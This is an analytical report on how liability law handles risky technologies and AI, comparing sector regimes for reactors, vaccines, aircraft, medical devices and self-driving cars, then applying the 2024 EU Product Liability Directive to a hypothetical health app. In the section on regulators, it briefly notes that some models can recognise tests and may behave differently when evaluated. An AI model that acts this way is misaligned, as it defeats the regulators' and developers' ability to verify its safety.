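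Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service notes that public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion, while liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. A federal judge struck the Act down in the 1970s, partly because it might encourage irresponsibility, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the cap left the strict licensing process intact, and that a utility would lose heavily in any serious accident because its own plant would be damaged.

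His second reason applies poorly to AI. A reactor accident destroys the reactor, but a model that helps someone make a weapon does not damage its developer's data centres. The developer might lose customers or face a ban, though neither is as certain as the loss of the reactor.

Price-Anderson was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that rules for one technology entrench the companies they cover and become hard to update. The survival of the Act's liability cap gives that warning some support, but Congress did change who pays. In 1957 the government was responsible for $500 million of a $560 million limit. By 1978 its share had fallen to $105 million, and today the industry provides the whole fund for large reactors.

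### Vaccines

Vaccines got their own liability rules in the United States after a shortage. The Supreme Court recounts the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Many parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for their children's disabilities. Manufacturers faced nine lawsuits over it between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, supplies ran short.

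The general law had offered vaccine makers only uncertain protection. An official comment on section 402A exempted "unavoidably unsafe" products and gave the rabies vaccine as an example. Some courts applied this exemption to all properly made drugs with adequate warnings, while others required proof in each case that nobody could have made the product safer.

Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. An injured person first files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. An official table lists the known side effects of each vaccine and how soon they appear. If the injury and its timing match the table, the claimant need not prove that the vaccine caused it, and the government must pay unless it proves another cause. Other claimants must prove causation. No claimant has to show that the vaccine was defective. The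 fund covers medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and it pays $250,000 for a death.

A claimant who rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a vaccination in 1992, and her parents applied to the fund in 1995. The Act generally gives the official who hears a claim 240 days to decide it, but theirs was not refused until December 2002. The fund still paid $126,800 of the family's legal costs. The family then sued, arguing that Lederle should have used a safer design.

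The Supreme Court held that the Act bars all such claims. Most American tort law is state law, which Congress can override through what lawyers call federal preemption. Under the Court's reading, a vaccine maker remains liable for manufacturing errors and some failures to warn, but juries may not consider whether a different vaccine would have been safer. The majority thought Congress had sensibly left such judgments to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a national vaccine programme. It also observed that the FDA had never set out in regulations how it decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective.

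Justice Sotomayor dissented, doubting that those agencies could replace the pressure that lawsuits put on manufacturers to improve their designs. The funding gives her argument some force, because the tax depends on how many diseases a dose protects against, and a manufacturer that makes a safer version pays the same amount. Any reason to improve has to come from the regulator, doctors who choose between brands, or the company's concern for its reputation.

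### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. Manufacturers blamed product liability, because planes can fly for decades and any old one could still lead to a lawsuit. Others pointed to recessions and to competition from the old planes still flying.

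The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against a manufacturer once a plane is 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying scheduled services. A new part starts its own 18-year period. The cut-off does not protect a manufacturer that hid safety information from the aviation regulator, and it does not apply to claims over harm to people on the ground or to patients on board for emergency treatment.

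Before the cut-off, claimants must prove what state law normally requires. After it, they can sue the pilot, the owner or a mechanic, but no fund compensates them if none of these is both at fault and able to pay. The Act required little of manufacturers in exchange. They already needed federal approval for their designs, and although Cessna kept its political commitment to resume production if the bill passed, the law did not require it to.

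Europe's 1985 directive had already given every manufacturer a shorter cut-off of ten years, so such a limit does not need a sector-specific regime. The limit would also do little for most AI developers, who replace their models every year or so and face more risk from a new model than from one released 18 years ago.

### High-risk medical devices

Medical device makers obtained their protection less directly. In the early 1970s, an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield caused serious infections and several deaths. Congress responded in 1976 by requiring federal approval for the riskiest new devices. In the same law, Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but did not specify whether a jury's verdict counted as one.

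In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of a balloon catheter barred Charles Riegel's claims about its design and labelling. The catheter had burst in his artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. The Court reasoned that a verdict for Riegel would have required a different device from the one the agency had approved. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped.

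The protection depends on how thoroughly the agency has checked the device. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full application, but only about 20 on a device that its maker presented as equivalent to one already on sale. In 2005 it fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148 by the quicker route. The Court ruled in 1996 that the quicker route does not block design claims, because the agency compares the device with an older one without judging whether either is safe.

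A patient injured by a fully approved device can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law provides a matching claim. The patient needs evidence of the breach, and much of it is in the company's own records. No fund compensates patients whose claims fail. Justice Ginsburg argued in her dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients and was unlikely to have taken away their only remedy without saying so.

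Federal approval does not always bar lawsuits. A year after *Riegel*, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue over the drug's warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label. Congress had written no comparable bar for prescription drugs. Carmakers that meet federal safety standards can also still face most claims. The Court barred a claim over a missing airbag in 2000 because the regulator had wanted a mix of airbags and other restraints on the roads. In 2011 it allowed a claim over a seat with only a lap belt, which federal rules permitted, because the regulator had no similar reason for leaving carmakers the choice. A company that hopes to use compliance as a defence therefore needs a statute that bars claims, or evidence that a lawsuit would defeat what the regulator was trying to do.

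### Automated vehicles in Britain

Britain wrote its liability rule for self-driving cars before any were in ordinary use. British drivers must carry insurance that pays for injuries they carelessly cause to others. When a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat may have done nothing wrong. An injured cyclist would then have to claim against the manufacturer and prove that the car was defective, which is slower and more expensive than an ordinary motor claim.

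The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first. The victim must show that the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The person in the driving seat can claim too. Compensation for injury is uncapped, and compensation for property damage is limited to £1.2 million per accident, as in ordinary motor insurance. An insurer may refuse to pay an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical software update, but it must still pay a stranger the car hit.

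The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The ordinary law of negligence and defects governs that claim, so the sector rule adds to the horizontal one. In terms of Shavell's formula, the sector rule may raise the chance that the company responsible faces a claim, because a motor insurer has lawyers, engineers and records of many similar crashes, which an injured cyclist lacks. Insurers may still decide that small claims are not worth pursuing, in which case car owners pay through their premiums and the manufacturer bears little of the cost.

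The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a requirement that the government authorise self-driving vehicles in advance, using a safety standard at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and it commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. The person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences while the car is in control. Manufacturers accepted continuing supervision without receiving any cap or bar on claims, but they gained a clear legal route to market and customers who can buy insurance.

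### The recurring bargain

Four elements recur in these regimes, though only the nuclear one has them all in full.

| Regime | One party pays first | Compulsory cover or fund | Capped or barred claims | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Operator, through its insurance | Private insurance and industry pool | About $16.3 billion per accident | Reactor licence |
| Vaccines, US | Public fund | Tax on each dose | Design claims barred | FDA licence |
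| Small aircraft, US | No | No | Most claims barred after 18 years | Federal design approval |
| High-risk devices, US | No | No | Most design and warning claims barred | Full FDA approval |
| Automated vehicles, Britain | Motor insurer | Motor insurance | Property damage only | Government authorisation |

Approval before use is the only element that all five regimes fully share. A company that the law protects from claims has less reason to take care, as does one that cannot pay damages. But in each American case a regulator had already examined the product, and legislators or judges could cite that review.

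Victims did much better in some of these bargains than in others. People hurt by a reactor or a vaccine gave up some claims but gained a fund that can pay them. People hurt by a self-driving car in Britain gained an insurer to claim from and gave up nothing. Patients with a faulty approved device and passengers in a 19-year-old plane lost claims and got no new source of compensation. The device and aircraft rules were therefore hardly bargains, because the companies gave almost nothing they did not already owe.

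*Law Proofing the Future* implies that organised industries will obtain such favours, and manufacturers did press for the nuclear and aircraft laws. The vaccine law fits its theory less well, because general product law was failing many of the people it was meant to help as well as the companies. Injured families complained that lawsuits were too slow and expensive, and public health officials feared that vaccination rates would fall.

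### Which preconditions does AI meet?

The American exceptions for reactors, vaccines and aircraft all followed warnings that a useful product would disappear or never arrive. AI developers have released powerful models to the public without any special protection from lawsuits. A few very large verdicts could lead them to withhold products, perhaps first in smaller markets such as AI for rare diseases. But AI has not yet had anything like the vaccine shortage of 1984, so the most persuasive reason for limiting claims is missing.

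A known hazard also lets lawmakers simplify what victims must prove. The vaccine table works because doctors can list the side effects and say when they should appear. The British rule can depend on whether a car was driving itself when it crashed. Some uses of AI allow equally simple tests. One might be whether a dosing program recommended a tenfold overdose. Nobody can write a similar table for a general-purpose model, whose harms might include a fraud, a bad diagnosis or help with a cyberattack. Lawmakers could write special rules for a few of these harms and leave the rest to general law, but they would have to know which ones to choose.

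Some industries got their own liability rules before they were established. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act before the United States had a large commercial nuclear reactor in service, and Britain legislated for self-driving cars years before it could authorise one. In both cases, however, lawmakers could identify who was responsible, since a reactor has a licensed operator and a car on the road has an insurer. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so regulators could identify them through licensing too. It would be much harder to identify everyone who adapts a model after its developer has published it for anyone to download.

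A competent regulator is the hardest condition to meet for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute that requires a regulator to find a general-purpose model safe before its release. Even if they did, approval might be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a catheter. Developers update their models often and customers connect them to new tools, whereas the manufacturer of an approved device must generally return to the FDA before making a change that affects safety. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and might behave differently when tested, which is not a concern with a catheter.

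Barring design claims would also block a larger share of claims against AI developers than it did against vaccine makers. Vaccine makers can still face claims over a contaminated batch, but software rarely has manufacturing defects, and poor alignment is a design problem. If approval protected AI developers from design claims, as it does the makers of high-risk medical devices, the regulator's tests would have to catch nearly all the design defects that courts could no longer examine.

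Driverless cars come closest to meeting all these conditions. Their typical accident is familiar, compulsory insurance already exists, and an authority can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The British Acts show that a sector rule can pay victims quickly while leaving the manufacturer subject to general liability law. A similar rule might suit a hospital dosing program. The hospital's insurer would pay the patient and then seek to recover the money from the software firm or the developer. No single insurer or safety agency covers a general-purpose model sold to every industry.

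## Did safety improve when liability rules changed?

Legislatures don't assign liability rules at random, so economists compare companies affected by a change in the law, or in the risk of lawsuits, with similar companies that weren't affected. Much of this research covers American medicine and aviation. It shows fairly convincingly that companies and users respond to liability. It is harder to say whether products became safer, because many of the studies measure patents or new products instead of injuries.

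### Research spending and patents

Viscusi and Moore (1993, *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*) studied whether American manufacturers with higher liability costs did more or less research. They used data on large companies in many industries in the mid-1980s and measured liability by what each company spent on product liability insurance. At the average level of these costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced that spending. Liability affected research on products more than research on manufacturing processes, which fits a period when claims over defective designs were becoming more prominent.

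Comparing different companies over the same few years can mislead, because a company that makes complicated products may pay high premiums and do a lot of research for that reason alone. The 15% also covers all kinds of research, so it could include work on a quieter lawnmower as well as a safer one. However, the reversal at high costs matches Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of driverless cars, in which too much liability leads the company to abandon the product.

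Changes in state law allow a better comparison. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, working paper 2016, published 2017) compared patents for medical instruments between 1985 and 2005 in states with and without caps on damages for pain and suffering. The caps reduced patenting by about 14%, and most of the fall came more than five years after a law passed. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in the states that adopted caps is an unlikely explanation.

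The caps mainly protected doctors, not the companies that make devices. Galasso and Luo think that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that reduces the risk of a bad outcome, such as a device that positions a patient for quick insertion of a breathing tube. A cap weakens that demand, so inventors patent less. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly changed in dentistry, which supports this explanation.

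This result suggests that liability for hospitals and doctors who use AI could influence a developer even if nobody sues it. If hospitals must pay for overdoses, they have a reason to prefer a dosing program that makes fewer errors, and the software firm has a reason to build it on a model that makes fewer errors. This works only if buyers can tell which model is safer, which is often hard with AI.

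### Accidents in small aircraft

A 1994 law ended most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, which gave economists an unusually clean natural experiment. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents suddenly become less common when a plane passes that age, the cause must be a change in how people fly and maintain it.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, a 2008 working paper by Helland and Tabarrok that was published in 2012, used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from a federal registry of more than 210,000. In an average year between 1982 and 2003, about 0.74% of the planes had an accident. Losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced that figure by about 0.08 percentage points, or 11%. The result was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok repeated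 the analysis as if the law dated from 1987. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post summarising the published version, Tabarrok puts the overall fall at 13.6%.

Owners retired old planes sooner, and night flying fell by about two-thirds from an already low level. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Some of the improvement therefore came from less flying, and some from more careful flying. It is a little surprising that people who were already risking their lives became more careful once they could no longer sue. But some decisions, such as whether to fly after dark, may be close enough that losing possible compensation changes them.

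These results support Shavell's prediction that full compensation leaves victims with less reason to take care. They don't show that liability had failed to make aircraft designs safer, because the study holds the design fixed. For AI, the result matters most where users keep some control. Like a pilot, a doctor who can check a dose can help prevent harm. A passenger in a driverless car can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, so reduced care by users would be a weaker objection to manufacturer liability. Galasso and Luo, in *Punishing Robots*, expect driverless cars to move lawsuits from drivers to manufacturers.

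Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found a different way for liability to make flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. According to Nelson and Drews, this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose home-built planes, which crash more often. The estimate assumes that liability caused the collapse in sales, which is disputed. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would also apply to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, because higher prices would lead more people to keep driving themselves.

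### Lawsuits against medical device makers

The threat of a lawsuit may affect a company differently from an actual lawsuit. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024 working paper, published in 2026), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in 37 episodes with a total of 215,483 individual cases.

While the litigation continued, typically for about seven years, a company was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device in the same product category. Competitors' applications in that category also fell, though by less. Applications in other categories did not fall, and those in the affected category recovered soon after the cases ended. The companies kept filing patents throughout, so they seem to have kept inventing but delayed bringing their inventions to market.

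Rules of evidence may cause some of the delay. A company that redesigns a device during a lawsuit may help the other side argue that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution. States differ on whether a jury may hear about the redesign. This could be a serious problem for AI developers, who can update a model far more easily than a manufacturer can redesign a hip joint. A developer facing a lawsuit should not have to choose between fixing a fault and protecting its defense.

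Some evidence suggests the new devices were also safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of all reported problems for devices introduced during litigation, by about 21 percentage points, and a still smaller share for those introduced afterwards. Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates because they had no data on how often doctors used each device. Their figures would also overstate the safety gain if doctors avoided using the new devices on their sickest patients.

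Their second measure, patents, comes closer to safety research. They counted a patent as safety-related if its title or summary contained words such as "safe", "error" or "failure". About 6.6% of the companies' device patents did. The share rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation and then returned to its earlier level. Even a temporary increase in safety research can have a lasting effect if later products use the results.

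The study also shows how much liability depends on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected reports on about 100 categories of device in an undisclosed database. Reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely, but reports in the hidden one did not. In terms of Shavell's formula, secrecy lowered the chance that anyone would sue. If developers keep reports of AI failures private, neither a horizontal nor a sector-specific regime will put much pressure on them.

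In 2008 the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel* reduced manufacturers' liability by blocking most design claims over fully approved medical devices. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over these devices then fell relative to litigation over other high-risk devices that had come through the FDA's quicker route. The remaining lawsuits no longer slowed the introduction of new products, perhaps because fewer of them concerned design.

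*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that device approvals after *Riegel* rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which suggests that some of the liability had moved to them. The study is the most direct evidence of how companies respond when meeting a regulator's requirements protects them from claims. But approval counts can't show whether the increase in high-risk devices meant that patients got useful treatments sooner or that manufacturers took less care.

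### When DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer made by DuPont, a large chemical company that earned a few thousand dollars in total from this use. The implants turned out to break apart and damage bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, its patients brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

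Lawsuits over silicone breast implants reached other suppliers at about the same time. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of those that stayed demanded proof that the buyer could cover any claims.

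*When does product liability risk chill innovation*, a 2019 working paper by Galasso and Luo that was published in 2022, compared patents for implants, whose makers had depended on these materials, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would reflect the loss of supplies and not the failures of those two products. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies reduced their patenting more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' patents for polymers did not fall.

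A simple model explains why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the values that implant makers place on a unit of material are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The material costs nothing to make, but each unit sold exposes the supplier to an expected liability of *l*. At a price of *p*, the supplier earns (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. At that price, it sells to a fraction (1 − *l*)/2 of the implant makers. As *l* rises, the price goes up and sales shrink. Once *l* reaches 1, the supplier can't make money from implant makers at any price, so it stops selling to them. Its sales to carmakers and textile firms continue, which is why its own research hardly suffers.

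A developer that sells one general-purpose model to many deployers is in a similar position. Galasso and Luo draw this comparison themselves, describing AI as a field where harm is hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a common input are start-ups that might go bankrupt. If a small software firm went bankrupt after its dosing program caused a series of overdoses, the patients would probably sue the developer of the underlying model. The developer might then stop selling to all medical firms, including careful ones, while continuing to sell to banks.

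The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. DuPont sold an ordinary material and told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgement. A model's answer may itself cause an injury, and the developer can change how the model answers. Implants also made up a trivial share of suppliers' revenue, whereas a developer might find medicine too valuable a market to abandon. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it from one industry.

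In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices had cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. The sector-specific exemption seems to have reversed a decline in patenting that occurred under general product liability law. The same exemption would be riskier for AI, because it would protect the company most able to correct a faulty model.

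### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the costs of product liability claims by customers often exceed the benefits. They count as benefits only what these claims add to the protections customers would have without them. Companies would still lose sales if their products hurt people, many would still have to meet safety regulations, and insurance would still pay many of the victims.

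Customers can punish a company severely by buying less, but not always for the right reasons. The market share of Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died in 1982 after taking contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although a government study later attributed the problem to the drivers.

Polinsky and Shavell weigh the benefits of liability against its legal costs. For each dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend an average of more than a dollar on legal expenses. In the earlier example of a billion-dollar AI accident, the best level of care saved society $15 million overall and left $15 million in expected damages. If victims received those damages in full, legal expenses at the average rate would exceed the $15 million gain. This comparison is rough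 because a single enormous claim might cost less to litigate per dollar of damages.

Polinsky and Shavell doubt the value of liability mainly for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, whose faults attract journalists and regulators. They report that liability produced no measurable improvement in safety for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. They see a stronger case for liability when a local firm sells a few space heaters, because a fault might go unnoticed. The case is also stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because they are not customers who can stop buying. They did not ask courts or legislatures to change the law immediately.

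Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that Polinsky and Shavell came nowhere near proving their claim, even counting only the benefits they considered, and that they ignored others. Goldberg and Zipursky think the case for some form of product liability is easy to make, whether the rule requires fault or a defect. Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

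This dispute is hard to resolve because the evidence is thin. When a study finds no measurable effect on safety, liability may have done nothing, or the data may have been too crude to detect an effect. Polinsky and Shavell can reply that the legal costs are certain while the benefits are not. Later research on medical devices weakens their position somewhat, because it found signs of safer products in an industry that already had a strong regulator. It does not refute them, since mass litigation also brings bad publicity, and lost sales may have caused part of the improvement.

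Polinsky and Shavell's argument that liability is least needed for widely sold products is less convincing for general-purpose AI models. These models are very widely sold, but the argument also relies on regulation, which is much weaker for them than for cars or drugs. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that customers react weakly to harms that are rare, delayed or hard to trace, as many AI harms would be. Their reasoning therefore leaves a good case for liability to bystanders and a reasonable case for liability for harms that customers would not notice.

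### How far the evidence applies to AI

None of these studies examines companies that develop AI models, and their measures would work poorly for such companies. Much of the work on alignment and pre-release testing would never appear in a patent. A more useful study would compare developers' spending on that work, and the number of serious failures, before and after a change in the law. Developers would have to disclose both figures.

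A verdict would also come too late to affect how an AI developer tested the model in question. Litigation over a medical device takes about seven years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. Liability would therefore have to work mainly through developers' expectations of it. It is mildly encouraging that higher expected liability usually went with more research in both Viscusi and Moore's work and the study of damage caps.

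Courts may also treat new technology more harshly than these results imply. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar dangers to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If judges treat AI the same way, a developer could face more liability for a safe driverless car than a carmaker faces for an ordinary car. That would discourage the kind of innovation that Nelson and Drews think small aircraft needed.

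The evidence is weakest on the choice between horizontal and sector-specific regimes. Most of these studies compare more liability with less within one industry, and none was designed to compare a general rule with a sector rule. Studies of damage caps come closest, because some states capped damages in all injury cases and others only in medical malpractice. Galasso and Luo repeated their analysis without the states that had malpractice-only caps and got similar results. Medical inventors therefore seem to have reacted to the general caps much as they did to caps overall. Galasso and Luo did not study how the general caps affected research in other industries, where horizontal and sector-specific rules would differ most.

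## What does the EU Product Liability Directive do for AI?

The European Union is about to apply a horizontal regime to AI on a large scale. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products that reached the market after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covered only those from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

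An app that was on sale before the new directive applies stays under the old law. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a major upgrade could bring an old app under the new rules.

Suppose in January 2027 a woman called Marta subscribes to a newly launched health app. The app reads her smartwatch's heart sensor, and a general-purpose model explains the readings and advises her whether to see a doctor. A small European firm makes the app, and an American developer supplies the model over the internet. In March the firm switches to a newer version of the model. In April the watch records an irregular heartbeat for several days, but the app tells Marta she is only tired. A week later she has a stroke and misses six months of work.

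### Is the app a product?

Article 4 lists software as a product. In the preamble, the European Union adds that software is a product whether it is stored on a phone or runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The app and the model are therefore both products, and the model is also a component of the app.

A court would probably treat the bad advice Marta received as a software failure, though the app firm might argue that it was information, which the directive does not cover. The app produced the advice by processing her own readings, and the preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". An e-book about heart disease, by contrast, would be information. A chatbot that repeats a false statement from a website would be harder to classify.

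The watch's maker could also be liable if it supplied the app or agreed to its integration. The preamble gives health monitoring through a product's sensors as an example of a "related service", which counts as a component of that product. But making the connection technically possible does not by itself count as agreeing to an app's integration, so Marta probably has no claim against the watch company.

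The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the app firm had used a model published by volunteers, Marta could sue the firm but not the volunteers. Software counts as commercial, even if it is free, when its supplier takes personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that publishes a model for free, collects no data from it, and hopes to sell other services to its users.

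### Which losses count?

Marta's stroke is a personal injury, so she can claim her medical costs and lost income. National law decides whether she can also claim for pain and suffering. The new directive removes the old one's €500 deduction from property damage claims and no longer lets states cap a manufacturer's total liability.

The Directive treats property and data differently. If a defective app destroyed a laptop that Marta used for both work and leisure, she could claim for the laptop but not for files she also used for work, because legislators feared too many lawsuits over data. She also could not claim for files she could restore from a backup at no cost. Data leaks fall under data protection law instead.

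Many of the losses that AI causes fall outside the directive:

- **Losses of companies.** Only natural persons can claim, so Marta's employer cannot recover the cost of a temporary replacement. A health insurer that paid her bills may be able to take over her claim.
- **Property used only for work.** A self-employed photographer could not claim for a camera that she never used privately.
- **Purely financial loss.** ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who hand their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses. If an agent sent a European customer's savings to the wrong account, the directive would give that customer no claim against the agent's maker.
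- **Discrimination.** If Marta's app worked worse for women, she could still claim for the stroke. A woman whom an insurer's AI unfairly refused to cover would need to rely on discrimination law.

Victims may still have claims under contract law, negligence or data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. But the directive itself puts almost no pressure on companies that make AI for hiring or lending, however badly their products work.

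### Was the app defective?

The court asks what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not what Marta expected. It considers all the circumstances, including the app's design, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so also counts. This helps Marta more if the firm advertised the app as a heart monitor than if it called the app a fitness diary. A notice telling users not to rely on the app would not be enough to protect the firm, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

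The court must also consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The app firm could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had programmed the mistake.

Under the directive, the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Without this rule, an AI developer would create evidence against its old models every time it released a new one.

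The directive's preamble allows a court to find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This passage was written with devices such as pacemakers in mind, but it could matter a great deal for software. Every copy of an app version is the same, so one successful claim might make thousands of others much easier.

The directive doesn't specify how well an AI system must perform. If an app that detects dangerous heart rhythms misses 2% of them, a court could compare it with a cardiologist, with rival apps or with having no app, and whether it finds the app defective might depend on which comparison it chooses.

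### Who is liable?

The app firm is liable as the manufacturer of the whole product, including the model inside it. The developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. Marta can claim the full amount from either. Because the developer is American, she may also be able to claim from its importer or its official representative in the EU. An app store is liable only in narrow circumstances, for example if it appeared to be the seller and failed to identify a responsible company within a month of her request.

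The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the app's design or in the firm's instructions. It could argue that its model answers general questions well and that the firm should never have used it to interpret heart readings. If the firm substantially modified the model without the developer's involvement, perhaps by retraining it on heart recordings, the firm might count as the manufacturer of the modified model.

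A company that pays Marta can try to recover some of the money from the other company, but national law governs that claim. The directive voids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim, but generally not terms that divide the cost between companies. A large developer could therefore use its contract to leave a small app firm with most of the bill, unless Marta sues the developer directly. The directive also allows a manufacturer to give up its claim against a small software supplier. This protects start-ups that sell components, but not those that build on a large company's model.

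### How can Marta prove it?

Most of the evidence is in the companies' files. After starting proceedings, Marta could make her claim plausible with her watch readings, the app's messages and a cardiologist's opinion. The court must then order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, which could include tests comparing the two versions of the model. The court can require them to present the evidence clearly, and a company may have to compile new documents from its data. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by closing hearings or allowing redactions. Defendants can also request evidence, such as Marta's medical history.

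This will be a large change in some countries. Belgium's government accepts that the new disclosure duty goes beyond its existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. The directive imposes the duty only on the parties to a case, and national law determines what outsiders must disclose. Marta therefore has a reason to sue the developer even if the app firm could pay her in full.

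She normally has to prove both the defect and its causal link to her stroke, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use

Marta's best route might be to show that the firm breached safety rules. EU law generally treats software that diagnoses illness as a medical device, whose safety the maker must demonstrate before selling it. If the firm skipped that step, the court could presume a defect. The court could also presume one if the law required the app to keep logs and it kept none. An obvious malfunction, such as the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle, would be harder to show because a wrong answer can sound plausible.

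Once Marta has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. Stroke is a well-known consequence of some untreated irregular heartbeats.

If none of this is enough, the court must still presume a defect, causation or both when she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, even after disclosure, and can show that they are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard. Suppose the disclosed tests show that the old version missed 1% of dangerous rhythms and the new one misses 6%. About five in six of the new version's misses would not have happened without the update, so the update probably caused the miss in her case.

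The companies can rebut every presumption, for example by showing that treatment would not have prevented this stroke, or that Marta's doctor had also told her not to worry. Proving that they had been careful would not help them, because their liability is strict.

### Updates and the state of knowledge

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The app firm could show this, since the fault arrived with the March update. But the defence is not available when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, whether software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

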